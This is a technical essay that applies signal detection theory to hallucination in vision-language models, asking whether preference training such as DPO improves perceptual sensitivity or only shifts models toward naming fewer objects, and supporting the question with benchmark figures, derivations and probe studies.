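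People change their criterion when targets become rare. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people in a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, 16% when 10% of trials did, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe reports that when people searched for tools hidden among overlapping objects, as in an X-ray of a suitcase, they also made fewer false alarms if targets were rare. When targets were very common, people missed fewer of them and made more false alarms. A shift in criterion would produce this trade-off, though Wolfe thinks it explains only part of the effect. People also tend to stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and the resulting misses are search errors.

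In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers, while the practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in the clinic. The false positive rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, but the difference wasn't significant.

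These rates put $c$ at −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic. But $d'$ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 compared with 1.79. With only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, that difference in $d'$ could easily be chance. The settings also differed in more than prevalence, since no patient's care depended on the laboratory readings. Still, the radiologists could detect the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. Each was found by at least one laboratory reader, and seven were found by all six.

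Most of the remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory didn't reduce the effect, but a burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback before the rare-target trials seemed to help. So feedback on answers can probably shift a person's criterion, and the shift can last for a while after the feedback stops.

### Fewer hallucinations and fewer objects

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems, which may hallucinate because they lack the knowledge or because their criterion is too liberal. But benchmarks for image descriptions don't usually report $d'$ or $c$. AMBER, one of the most widely used, reports coverage and a hallucination rate. Coverage is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as the share of responses that contain hallucinations.

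Wang and colleagues published a dated but well-controlled comparison in 2024. They trained each of two open models twice on the same 10,000 preference pairs with the same settings, once with ordinary DPO and once with their own mDPO, which adds pairs that differ in the image.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B after DPO | 58.9% | 74.1% |
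| Bunny-3B after mDPO | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after mDPO | 24.5% | 52.4% |

After mDPO, Bunny hallucinated much less but also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, as a more cautious observer would. But LLaVA's hallucination rate fell by about ten points while its coverage rose slightly. After ordinary DPO, LLaVA mentioned more real objects at almost the same hallucination rate. So preference training doesn't always make a model more cautious. Bunny began with far higher coverage and far more hallucinations than LLaVA, so it may have had more room to become cautious, though two models are too few to establish that.

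More recent results mostly resemble Bunny's. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compares LLaVA-1.5-7B with four versions that other researchers had trained on preferences. The figures below come from CHAIR, a test that checks the objects in a description against a list of those in the image. Repeated mentions of the same object count once.

| Model | Hallucinated share of objects named | Share of real objects named | Objects per description | Words per description |
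|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 7.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 7.3% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 11.4% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 21.5% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four versions name fewer objects than the original model, including RLAIF-V, whose descriptions are slightly longer. All four also have lower coverage on AMBER, by 1.8 to 6.7 points.

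By a rough calculation, the original model named about 320 objects in 100 descriptions, and about 84 of them weren't in the image. RLAIF-V named about 220, of which about 16 weren't there. It therefore dropped roughly 68 hallucinated objects and 32 real ones. If it had dropped objects at random, only about a quarter of those dropped would have been hallucinations. But this doesn't prove that its sensitivity increased, because raising the original model's threshold would also remove the objects with the weakest evidence first, and a disproportionate number of those would be hallucinations.

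*Beyond Seeing* (2026) tested standard DPO and several variants that account for the severity of hallucinations. These methods cut the AMBER hallucination rate from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9%, while coverage fell much less, from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. The paper cautions that aggregate figures like these can't establish why hallucination fell. It recommends comparing the descriptions of each image before and after training to distinguish between hallucinations the model removed and real content it omitted.

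A similar trade-off appears without any training. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) tested six methods that change only how a model generates its answer. None achieved both the lowest hallucination and the highest coverage, and those with the largest reductions in hallucination often had much lower coverage. A model can therefore become more cautious with the same parameters, so a preference-trained model with fewer hallucinations and lower coverage has not necessarily learned anything new about images.

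The largest reductions are harder to interpret. Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, brought LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER hallucination rate down from 36.8% to 9.6% with DPO on pairs that they built using visual cues. Their main comparison doesn't include coverage, so the model might have achieved much of this by naming less. Yet its accuracy also rose from 33.4% to 35.4% on MMStar, from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP and from 61.9% to 64.4% on CV-Bench. These are benchmarks of questions about images with answers to choose from, and a model can't improve on them by leaving objects out of a description. (Nam and Jeong updated the vision encoder as well, so the gain could have come from there.)

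In the same comparison, RLAIF-V cut the hallucination rate to 15.8%, but its accuracy on CV-Bench dropped from 61.9% to 42.4%. So a model that hallucinates much less can become better or worse at answering other visual questions.

### Why coverage and hallucination rate don't give a $d'$

Coverage is close to the hit rate $H$, since it measures how many of the objects in the image the model mentions. AMBER's hallucination rate counts descriptions with at least one invented object, so it differs from the false alarm rate $F$, which should count how many of the absent objects the model mentions. A description with one invented object adds as much to the total as a description with five.

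The hallucination rate also depends on how much the model writes. If each of $n$ statements in a description independently has a probability $p$ of being a hallucination, the rate is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, a model that makes eight statements per description has a hallucination rate of 34%, and a model that makes five has a rate of 23%, even though its statements are no more accurate. AMBER's hallucination rate also includes wrong attributes and relations, while coverage counts only objects, so a model that stopped guessing at colors could lower its hallucination rate without changing its coverage.

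Putting Bunny's figures into the formula anyway would give a "$d'$" of 0.31 before mDPO and 0.76 after it. Bunny, the model that looks most like a cautious observer, would then appear to have more than doubled its sensitivity. These totals therefore do not reliably show either greater caution or greater sensitivity.

Radiologists and pathologists face the same difficulty when one image can contain several targets. A pathologist may mark one abnormal cell on a slide, miss another and mark a normal one, producing a hit, a miss and a false alarm in a single trial. Wolfe explains that for such tasks, researchers plot detections against the number of false alarms instead of a false alarm rate. For image descriptions, they could make the original model more or less cautious, plot its coverage against its hallucinated objects per image at each setting, and check whether the trained model lies above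 that curve. If it lies on the curve, the original model could have done equally well with a different criterion.

### Yes-or-no questions

Questions about whether an object is present do give a matched $H$ and $F$. *CAST* (2026) reports the full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two subsets of POPE, a benchmark of such questions. In one subset the absent objects are chosen at random, and in the other they are objects common in photographs. CAST steers the model's attention and involves no preference training, but its counts illustrate what can be learned from such data.

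| POPE subset | Version | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | Original | 0.907 | 0.183 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Common objects | CAST | 0.851 | 0.080 | 2.45 | 0.18 |
| Random objects | Original | 0.893 | 0.131 | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random objects | CAST | 0.860 | 0.055 | 2.68 | 0.26 |

CAST more than halved the false alarms on both subsets. The model moved from leaning toward "yes" to leaning toward "no", and $d'$ rose by 0.2 to 0.3.

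Even that rise may not be a gain in sensitivity, because the formula assumes that the two bell curves have equal widths. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three text models answering factual questions and found unequal widths under every condition. When an observer with unequal curves changes only the criterion, the points $(z(F), z(H))$ lie on a straight line with a slope other than 1. Cacioli's slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, an observer could move from $z(F) = 0$ and $z(H) = 1.2$ to $z(F) = -1$ and $z(H) = 0.6$ only by becoming stricter, and the calculated $d'$ would rise from 1.2 to 1.6.

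The line through CAST's two points has a slope of 0.56 for common objects, so a stricter criterion alone could explain that result. For random objects the slope is 0.35, below every slope Cacioli measured, which makes some real improvement more likely. But Cacioli's slopes come from another task, and settling the question requires measuring several points for each version of the model.

In the extreme case, a model can improve its benchmark score by no longer responding to the image. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) describes an intervention in the first layer of the model Liquid that lowered its share of "yes" answers on POPE from 78% to 0%. Its POPE score improved, but it produced only empty text when asked an open question. To rule out such cases, the paper computes the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" on every question, and requires the average gap to remain clearly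 different between questions about present objects and questions about absent ones.

Accuracy can also rank a model with worse perception above one with better perception. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 vision-language models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. With randomly chosen pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a $d'$ of 0.66 and was right 55.9% of the time, while InternVL3.5-30B had a lower $d'$, 0.57, but was right 61.2% of the time. An unbiased observer with a $d'$ of 0.66 would be right about 63% of the time, so bias lowered the smaller model's accuracy. Seventeen of the 18 models were biased toward "yes", and their bias was stronger on harder pairs.

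Some of that leaning may be a preference for the word "No" itself. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked text models whether using a certain tool was a wise choice, then reversed the question so that "no" meant using it. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for answering "No". Reversing questions about images would be an easy way to check whether a model that has stopped hallucinating on POPE has really become more careful about objects.

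### A moved criterion, a better readout and a better representation

A higher $d'$ in the answers can arise because the model represents the image better or because it makes better use of what it already represented. To tell these apart, researchers can compute a second $d'$ for a probe trained on the model's internal vectors. This second $d'$ estimates how much sensitivity the representation allows, though, as with any probe, the probe may miss information or rely on a correlated cue.

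Suppose that a model's answers about traffic lights have a $d'$ of 1.1 and a probe on the same photographs has a $d'$ of 2.5. Training could then change the model in these ways:

| Change | $c$ of the answers | $d'$ of the answers | $d'$ of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved criterion | Changes | Stays at 1.1 | Stays at 2.5 |
| Better readout | May change | Rises, at most to about 2.5 | Stays at 2.5 |
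| Better representation | May change | May rise | Rises above 2.5 |

A better readout corrects utilization failures, but representation failures require a better representation. Moving the criterion only trades misses for false alarms or the reverse, which can still be worthwhile if one kind of error is more harmful. If preference optimization mainly changes which answer a model selects and leaves its perception unchanged, it could be moving the criterion, improving the readout or both. Unchanged perception therefore doesn't show that the model has merely become more cautious.

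Training can shift the criterion alone. Dong and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations of text models, which made them more likely to recommend a tool, and then trained each original model to imitate its altered version. The criterion shifted in four models from three developers, with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose where a model had been too cautious and fell where it had been too permissive. When they trained on correct answers instead, sensitivity rose and the criterion also shifted. Neither procedure was preference optimization, but the contrast suggests that the effect of training depends heavily on the content of the training signal.

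### One judgment damaged and another repaired

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured answers and probes together in six open text models, before and after the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. This training includes SFT and usually preference optimization or reinforcement learning. To obtain a $d'$ that doesn't depend on the threshold, Laubrock used the gap between the log probabilities of the two possible answers and calculated

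$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

One judgment was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The $d'$ of the models' answers was often near zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, it fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. A stricter criterion can't explain a negative $d'$, so the evidence behind the answers ranked the texts in the wrong order. However, $d'$ fell with all three wordings of the prompt in only 8 of the 18 comparisons between a model before and after post-training.

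Laubrock also told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, much as the human experiments varied how often a target appeared. This moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and changed $d'$ by only 0.14.

The other judgment was whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every model, probes distinguished true statements from false ones with a $d'$ at or near the test's maximum of 4.54, both before and after post-training. Post-training raised the $d'$ of the models' own answers from −0.88 to the maximum in Apertus, an open Swiss model, and from 0.80 to 3.10 in OLMo 2, another open model. Both base models had answered "False" to almost everything, but shifting their criterion for answering "True" wouldn't have been enough, because their answers also did poorly at ranking true statements above false ones.

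These results probably reflect changes mostly in the readout, but in some cases the representation changed too. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned OLMo 2's vectors for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12, this reproduced 82% of the repair. The probe score had not revealed this change because it was already at its maximum. In Gemma 3 4B, the authorship of textbook summaries became harder for a probe to read at the position that produces the answer, with $d'$ falling by 0.90. A stable probe score at one position therefore doesn't guarantee that training left the whole representation unchanged.

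Where developers released intermediate versions, most of the change occurred during SFT. OLMo 2's $d'$ on the textbook summaries went from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT, then to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. In OLMo 3 Instruct, however, $d'$ on the chat messages fell from −0.09 to −0.30 at the DPO stage. Those preference stages probably weren't aimed at judgments of authorship or negation, so we can't infer from their small effect what pairs about either would have done.

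Laubrock tested targeted SFT by adding about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations. This training gave OLMo 2 a $d'$ of 2.18 on the newspaper segments, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. Probe results on the texts hardly changed, so the model had learned to use information that it already represented. On the chat messages, the same training lowered $d'$ to −0.58, although a probe could still detect authorship with a $d'$ of 1.32. Some features that indicate AI authorship in news indicate human authorship in chats, and the model's answers on chats still followed the news pattern.

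## What the preference objective can and cannot change

Laubrock's labeled examples taught language models to use information that they already represented. According to one argument, preference optimization can do no more than this with an image:

1. The loss depends on the model only through the probabilities that the model gives to answers.
2. The image affects those probabilities only through the visual tokens.
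3. If the encoder and the projector are frozen, two images with the same visual tokens get the same answers, whatever the language model learns.
4. Many training recipes freeze the encoder and the projector.

So if the color of a traffic light is missing from the visual tokens, training under such a recipe can't recover it. But the language model does a lot of processing between receiving the visual tokens and choosing a word, so we can't conclude that preference optimization only reselects answers and leaves perception unchanged.

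### The best possible model under the objective

DPO inherits its target from the older procedure with a separate reward model. For one image and question, Rafailov and colleagues look for the answer probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the penalty for drifting from the reference model. To find the maximum, define

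$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the definition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

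The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For any two answers, it follows that

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

In words, the best model starts from the reference model's log-odds and adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$.

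Suppose two chest X-rays, one with a nodule and one without, produce identical visual tokens. The model must answer either "nodule" or "no nodule", and it gives "nodule" a probability of 0.20 on both. If the reward for "nodule" is higher by 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of "nodule" by $e^3$, about 20, which raises them from 0.25 to 5. The probability is then 0.83 on both X-rays, so the model usually reports the nodule it used to miss, but it also usually reports one on the X-ray that has none.

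A slight preference is enough to cause this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.3 means the judge prefers "nodule" only 57% of the time. If the pairs for these two X-rays favored "nodule" and "no nodule" equally often, their effects would cancel and the probability would stay at 0.20.

In a second case, the two X-rays have different tokens, and the log-odds of "nodule" are −0.6 for the diseased X-ray and −2.6 for the healthy one. The corresponding probabilities are 0.35 and 0.07, so the model misses the nodule. A reward difference of 0.16 adds 1.6 to both log-odds, which become 1.0 and −1.0. The probabilities rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and both answers are now right. The log-odds still differ by 2.0, so the model is no better at telling the X-rays apart. The shift corrected the error by moving only the model's criterion. If the healthy X-ray had started with the higher log-odds,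 adding the same amount to both could not have made both answers right.

The reward may differ from one X-ray to the next, since the judge can look at the picture. The formula would then give "nodule" a high probability for the first X-ray and a low one for the second, even if their tokens were identical. No network could produce different probabilities from identical inputs. The solution in Rafailov and colleagues assumes a model that can represent any set of probabilities, so it describes the best conceivable model, which a developer may not be able to reach with frozen parts.

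### Why a loss on answers can change more than answers

DPO's loss depends only on output probabilities, but so do the losses used in SFT and pretraining. Pretraining builds nearly everything the model represents, so computing a loss from outputs doesn't restrict training to the last step before the output.

The gradient passes back through the whole network and changes whatever the developer hasn't frozen. Let $V$ stand for the visual tokens, $\theta_E$ for the parameters of a trainable encoder, and $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of $V$ with respect to $\theta_E$. The chain rule gives

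$$\nabla_{\theta_E} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\; J^{\top} \big[\nabla_V \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid V, q) - \nabla_V \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid V, q)\big]$$

The bracket describes how the visual tokens would have to change to make "red" more probable relative to "green", and $J$ converts this into changes to the encoder. On one photograph, the encoder could lower the loss by making everything look slightly more red. Over thousands of photographs with different right answers, that doesn't work, and the loss falls further if the tokens for red and green lights move apart.

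Song and colleagues updated every parameter and found what we would expect if this matters in practice. With a 3-billion-parameter language model and a mid-sized encoder, DPO beat SFT by 4.2 percentage points on questions about text and charts, by 2.4 points on other questions that depend heavily on vision, and by only about 0.3 points on questions that depend mainly on knowledge. Song and colleagues also measured changes in the encoder itself. But the benchmark gains alone can't show that the encoder was responsible, because training also updated the language model.

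*P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary preference pairs give the visual parts only a weak training signal. When an editor turns a bad answer into a good one by changing a few words, the two gradients in the bracket are similar, so they largely cancel. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the distance between two texts. I doubt this holds for the pairs that matter here. "Red" and "green" differ by one word, but they require opposite evidence from the image, so their gradients may point in very different directions.

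Even a strong gradient doesn't determine what the model will learn. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference between two answers into a part that it would have without the image and a part that the image adds:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, q)} = \Delta_t + \Delta_m$$

Suppose the model favors "green" before it receives the photograph, with $\Delta_t = -0.5$, and the photograph adds only $\Delta_m = 0.3$. The total is −0.2, so the model answers "green". Training can raise the total to 0.8 by adding 1 to either term, and the loss is the same in both cases. If it adds 1 to $\Delta_t$, the model will also lean toward "red" on photographs of green lights. This is especially a risk with pairs that a model can rank without the image.

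### Identical tokens and faint differences

The second premise holds for the standard design, in which the language model receives nothing from the image except the visual tokens. It also holds for Qwen3-VL, where extra features enter the first three layers, if those features count as visual tokens. It holds less well for a model that can zoom, because preference training can change the bounding box the model writes, and a different box brings new visual tokens, as in VisRL.

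The third premise certainly holds when two images produce identical tokens, since the language model then receives the same input twice. But this hardly ever happens. Qwen2.5-VL passes one medium-sized photograph to its language model as about 4.3 million numbers, and two different photographs won't match on all of them unless software shrinks both to the same pixels before the encoder receives them. Far more often, the tokens differ only slightly in the relevant respect, while other differences between the images are much larger.

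A faint difference is something that training can work with. In a simplified model, the log-odds of "nodule" are

$$s = a + w x$$

where $x$ is the evidence for a nodule in the visual tokens, $w$ is the weight that the language model gives to it, and $a$ is a general leaning. Let $x$ be 0.2 for the diseased X-ray and 0 for the healthy one, with $a = -1$ and $w = 1$. The log-odds are −0.8 and −1.0, and the model answers "no nodule" to both. If $w$ rises to 10, they become 1.0 and −1.0, and both answers are right. The encoder and the projector haven't changed.

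Ordinary preference pairs can produce this change. At the start of DPO, a pair that prefers "nodule" on the diseased X-ray moves $a$ and $w$ in proportion to $(1, x_1)$, where $x_1$ is that X-ray's evidence. A pair that prefers "no nodule" on the healthy one, with evidence $x_2$, moves them in proportion to $(-1, -x_2)$. Together they give

$$(\Delta a, \Delta w) \propto (0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

So balanced pairs increase the weight on the evidence without changing the model's general leaning, $a$. If all the pairs come from diseased X-rays, $a$ rises instead, and the model becomes more likely to report nodules in any X-ray. If the tokens are identical, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero and the model learns nothing from balanced pairs, which is the third premise.

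There's a limit to what amplification can do, because the evidence also varies among X-rays of the same kind. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.1, so that $d'$ for the evidence alone is 0.2/0.1 = 2. Suppose also that unrelated influences, such as the wording of the question, add variation with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds. Then the answers have

$$d' = \frac{0.2\,w}{\sqrt{(0.1\,w)^2 + 1}}$$

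which is 0.20 at $w = 1$ and 1.41 at $w = 10$, and never exceeds 2 however large $w$ becomes. This is the better readout of the previous section.

Feng and colleagues took 200 images, removed the key content from a copy of each, and plotted the language model's vector at the last token for both sets. In LLaVA, the two sets of points largely overlapped, both before and after DPO. This suggests that the model represents the difference between the images only faintly by the time it answers, and that ordinary DPO didn't obviously amplify that difference. But a plot in a few dimensions can hide a difference that a probe on the full vectors would find.

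### Visual work inside the language model

When the encoder and projector are frozen, an image's visual tokens stay the same, but training can still change what the language model extracts from them. In the clearest demonstration, *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train only the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plots of labeled points. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the model must find the point before reading off its position.

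Training on plots with 8 and 12 points raised accuracy on new plots with 20 points from 42.5% to 87.5%. Accuracy dropped to zero when a gray canvas replaced the test image. Training on gray canvases instead of plots produced almost none of the gain on real plots, so the model had learned from the images. The model also improved at two easier tasks that weren't in the training data. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 89% at reading the coordinate of a marked point, and from 62% to 95% at finding a point by its name.

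Most people would call this an improvement in perception, even though the visual tokens stayed the same. In the human scheme's terms, the model made fewer search errors and probably fewer recognition errors. The experiment shows what a language model can learn to do with frozen visual tokens, but because it used GRPO, it doesn't show whether DPO would teach the model the same thing.

Zhang, Li and colleagues come closer to answering that. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on its own answers with a variant of DPO, adding low-rank adapters only to the language model's attention blocks. The model wrote the preferred answer after receiving the image and an enlarged crop of the region it had attended to, and the rejected answer after receiving a copy of the image with that region partly erased. Training then presented both answers with the original image, so the model learned to answer as if it had the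 crop.

On TextVQA, average attention inside the answer's box, relative to the rest of the image, rose from 14.7 to 18.7. Among questions where this ratio was above 14, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.1%. Ordinary DPO on human preferences raised the ratio only to 15.6, and accuracy fell slightly, to 65.7%. The accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because the questions above the cutoff may differ between models. Still, preference training seems to have improved both where the model attends and how well it uses that region, without any change to the encoder.

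A second kind of pair trained the model to prefer, when shown a noisy image, an answer it had generated from the clean version. With moderate noise, the trained model scored over 4 points higher than the original on POPE's questions about objects. Zhang, Li and colleagues show it correctly answering questions about images that people can barely make out. Either the visual tokens still contained evidence that a person would miss, or the model had become better at guessing from context. Testing it on noisy images with the object edited out would help distinguish these explanations.

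Laubrock's work on text also suggests that post-training can change more than a model's last step. Laubrock built hybrids from the versions of Apertus before and after SFT. The pre-SFT model judged the authorship of textbook summaries with a $d'$ of 0.43. When its first 8 layers were replaced with those from the fine-tuned version and the other 24 were left unchanged, $d'$ fell to −0.50. So SFT affected this judgment largely through the early layers. An experiment in which Yoshida and colleagues replaced visual tokens suggests that Qwen3-VL-8B also takes most of the information it uses from those tokens in its early layers. If preference training on images acts on the same layers, it could change what the model extracts from the image as well as how it chooses among answers. Nobody has shown this for DPO with the same kind of hybrid.

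### Which parts recent methods train

The fourth premise is a claim about common practice. *MCM-DPO* (2025), which presents a method for describing social-media images for blind users, states that many works freeze the encoder to save computation and preserve its features. The table covers that paper, five works from earlier sections, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and *HEED* (2026), which trains a less compute-intensive model to imitate a larger one and then applies DPO.

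| Work | Encoder during preference training | What the training changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* | Frozen | Parts outside the encoder |
| Lu and colleagues | Frozen in all three models | Low-rank adapters |
| *HEED* | Frozen | Low-rank adapters on every other part |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Frozen | Low-rank adapters on the language model's attention |
| *MCM-DPO* | Frozen in some runs, trained in others | Language model and projector, with or without the encoder |
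| Song and colleagues | Trained | All parameters |
| Nam and Jeong | Trained | The encoder along with other parts |
| Wu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated |

Half of these eight works freeze the encoder throughout, which partly supports the premise, but eight works are too few to estimate how common the practice is. The premise also requires a frozen projector, and only the recipe of Zhang, Li and colleagues clearly has one. *HEED* puts adapters on the projector. If the projector is trainable, the argument applies only to images with the same encoder vectors, which still get the same answers. This is a weaker restriction, because the projector may not have been passing on all the useful evidence, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

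*MCM-DPO* measured how much difference freezing the encoder makes in practice by comparing all four combinations on LLaVA-1.6-7B. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with descriptions written by Pinterest users (higher is better). The last column is for the paper's own method, which adds preferences over images and over the text of the post.

| Encoder during SFT | Encoder during preference training | DPO | MCM-DPO |
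|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Frozen | 32.30 | 36.73 |
| Frozen | Trained | 31.33 | 36.51 |
| Trained | Frozen | 32.27 | 39.29 |
| Trained | Trained | 32.71 | 39.54 |

Unfreezing the encoder for the preference stage changed the score by less than one point in every case, and in two cases the score fell. Unfreezing it during SFT raised MCM-DPO's final score by about three points but DPO's by almost nothing. The preference stage used fewer than 10,000 pairs per platform and a learning rate one-fortieth of the SFT rate, so the encoder's weights may hardly have changed. Overlap in wording is also a poor measure of perception, since a model can increase it by adopting the style of Pinterest users.

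Results from other kinds of training also vary. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence on freezing the encoder as mixed for models that generate text, although training the encoder greatly improved its own model, which converts images and text into vectors for search. In a longer experiment with a trainable encoder, Ye and colleagues ran GRPO for 400 steps on geometry problems. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%. Its accuracy at locating named points, counted only when it was right on both versions of a plot, fell from 45.5% to about 41%. These runs also differed from the shorter ones in length and problem selection, so the trainable encoder may not be the cause. Still, training the encoder doesn't guarantee better perception.

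### Does training add abilities or bring them out?

A broader version of the reselection argument covers everything a model can do, not just vision. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as a way to select desired behavior from a model's "very wide *knowledge and abilities*". In their example, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

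Zhou and colleagues turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023. As Laubrock summarizes it, a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it the format and style of its answers. Laubrock considers the results on text largely consistent with the hypothesis, since the relevant information could usually be recovered with probes before post-training. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt also improved most of the models' authorship judgments without any training. But the changes from post-training acted through early layers and made some judgments much better and others much worse, so calling them "superficial" is misleading.

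The method of Lu and colleagues provides good evidence for this view in vision-language models, because nobody supplies an answer better than the model's own. LLaVA-1.5-7B describes an image, and its description becomes the preferred answer, mistakes included. To make the rejected answer, the model works without access to the image and replaces a sentence with an invented one about an absent object that often appears alongside those mentioned. The images and prompts were already in the model's SFT data.

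After DPO on 23,000 such pairs, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.0% to 38.1%. By itself, this isn't very impressive, because deleting the fifth sentence of the original model's descriptions lowers the share to 37.0%. But the model's score also rose from 62.3 to 66.7 on MMBench and from 30.5 to 33.5 on MM-Vet, two general tests of answering questions about images, and shorter descriptions couldn't have produced those gains. The pairs contained no new facts about the images, so the model must have made better use of abilities it already had. On MM-Vet, the only abilities that didn't improve were mathematics and reading text.

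Ye and colleagues found something similar with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with the encoder frozen, and accuracy with real test images rose by 23.8 points. When they replaced every training image with a gray canvas, accuracy still rose by 12.5 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases produced 78% of the full gain. A model can't learn to perceive diagrams from gray canvases, yet most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the test images, so the training must have helped the model use visual abilities it already had. Better formatting doesn't fully explain the result, because gray-canvas training produced about the same share of the full gain on questions where the original model had given a readable answer.

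Preference training can also make existing abilities harder to use. When Wu and colleagues applied DPO to LLaVA-1.5, its score for general helpfulness on LLaVA-Bench rose from 60.6 to 66.4, but its perception score on the MME benchmark fell from 1,496.7 to 1,356.7. A change in how the model answers short questions could explain the drop, so its visual representation may not have deteriorated.

Researchers can test for hidden abilities by sampling many answers to each question and counting the question as solved if any of them is right. If the model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is right is

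$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over questions. A model that is right only 5% of the time on a question has a 96% chance of getting it right at least once in 64 attempts. If training merely concentrates probability on answers that the original model already gave, the trained model should be far ahead at $k = 1$, and the original should catch up as $k$ grows.

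At large $k$, the original model may even overtake the trained one. Suppose the original has a 5% chance of solving one question and a 2% chance of solving another, and training changes these to 60% and 0%. The average at $k = 1$ rises from 3.5% to 30%. At $k = 256$, however, the original almost certainly solves both questions, while the trained model still solves only one. If the trained model instead stayed ahead at every large $k$, that would suggest it can now do things the original practically never did.

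On questions about images, a high pass@$k$ proves very little unless the answers are hard to guess or the researchers also run the test without the image. Someone guessing by coin toss, for example, has a 97% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right at least once in five attempts.

The plots of Ye and colleagues meet both conditions. Before training, the model answered each training question 16 times with the plot and 16 times without it. Without the plot, only 0.3% of its answers were right. With the plot, it gave at least one right and one wrong answer to nearly 93% of the questions, and did better on them than without it. So the original model could already solve almost all of its training problems some of the time, and GRPO depends on such occasional successes.

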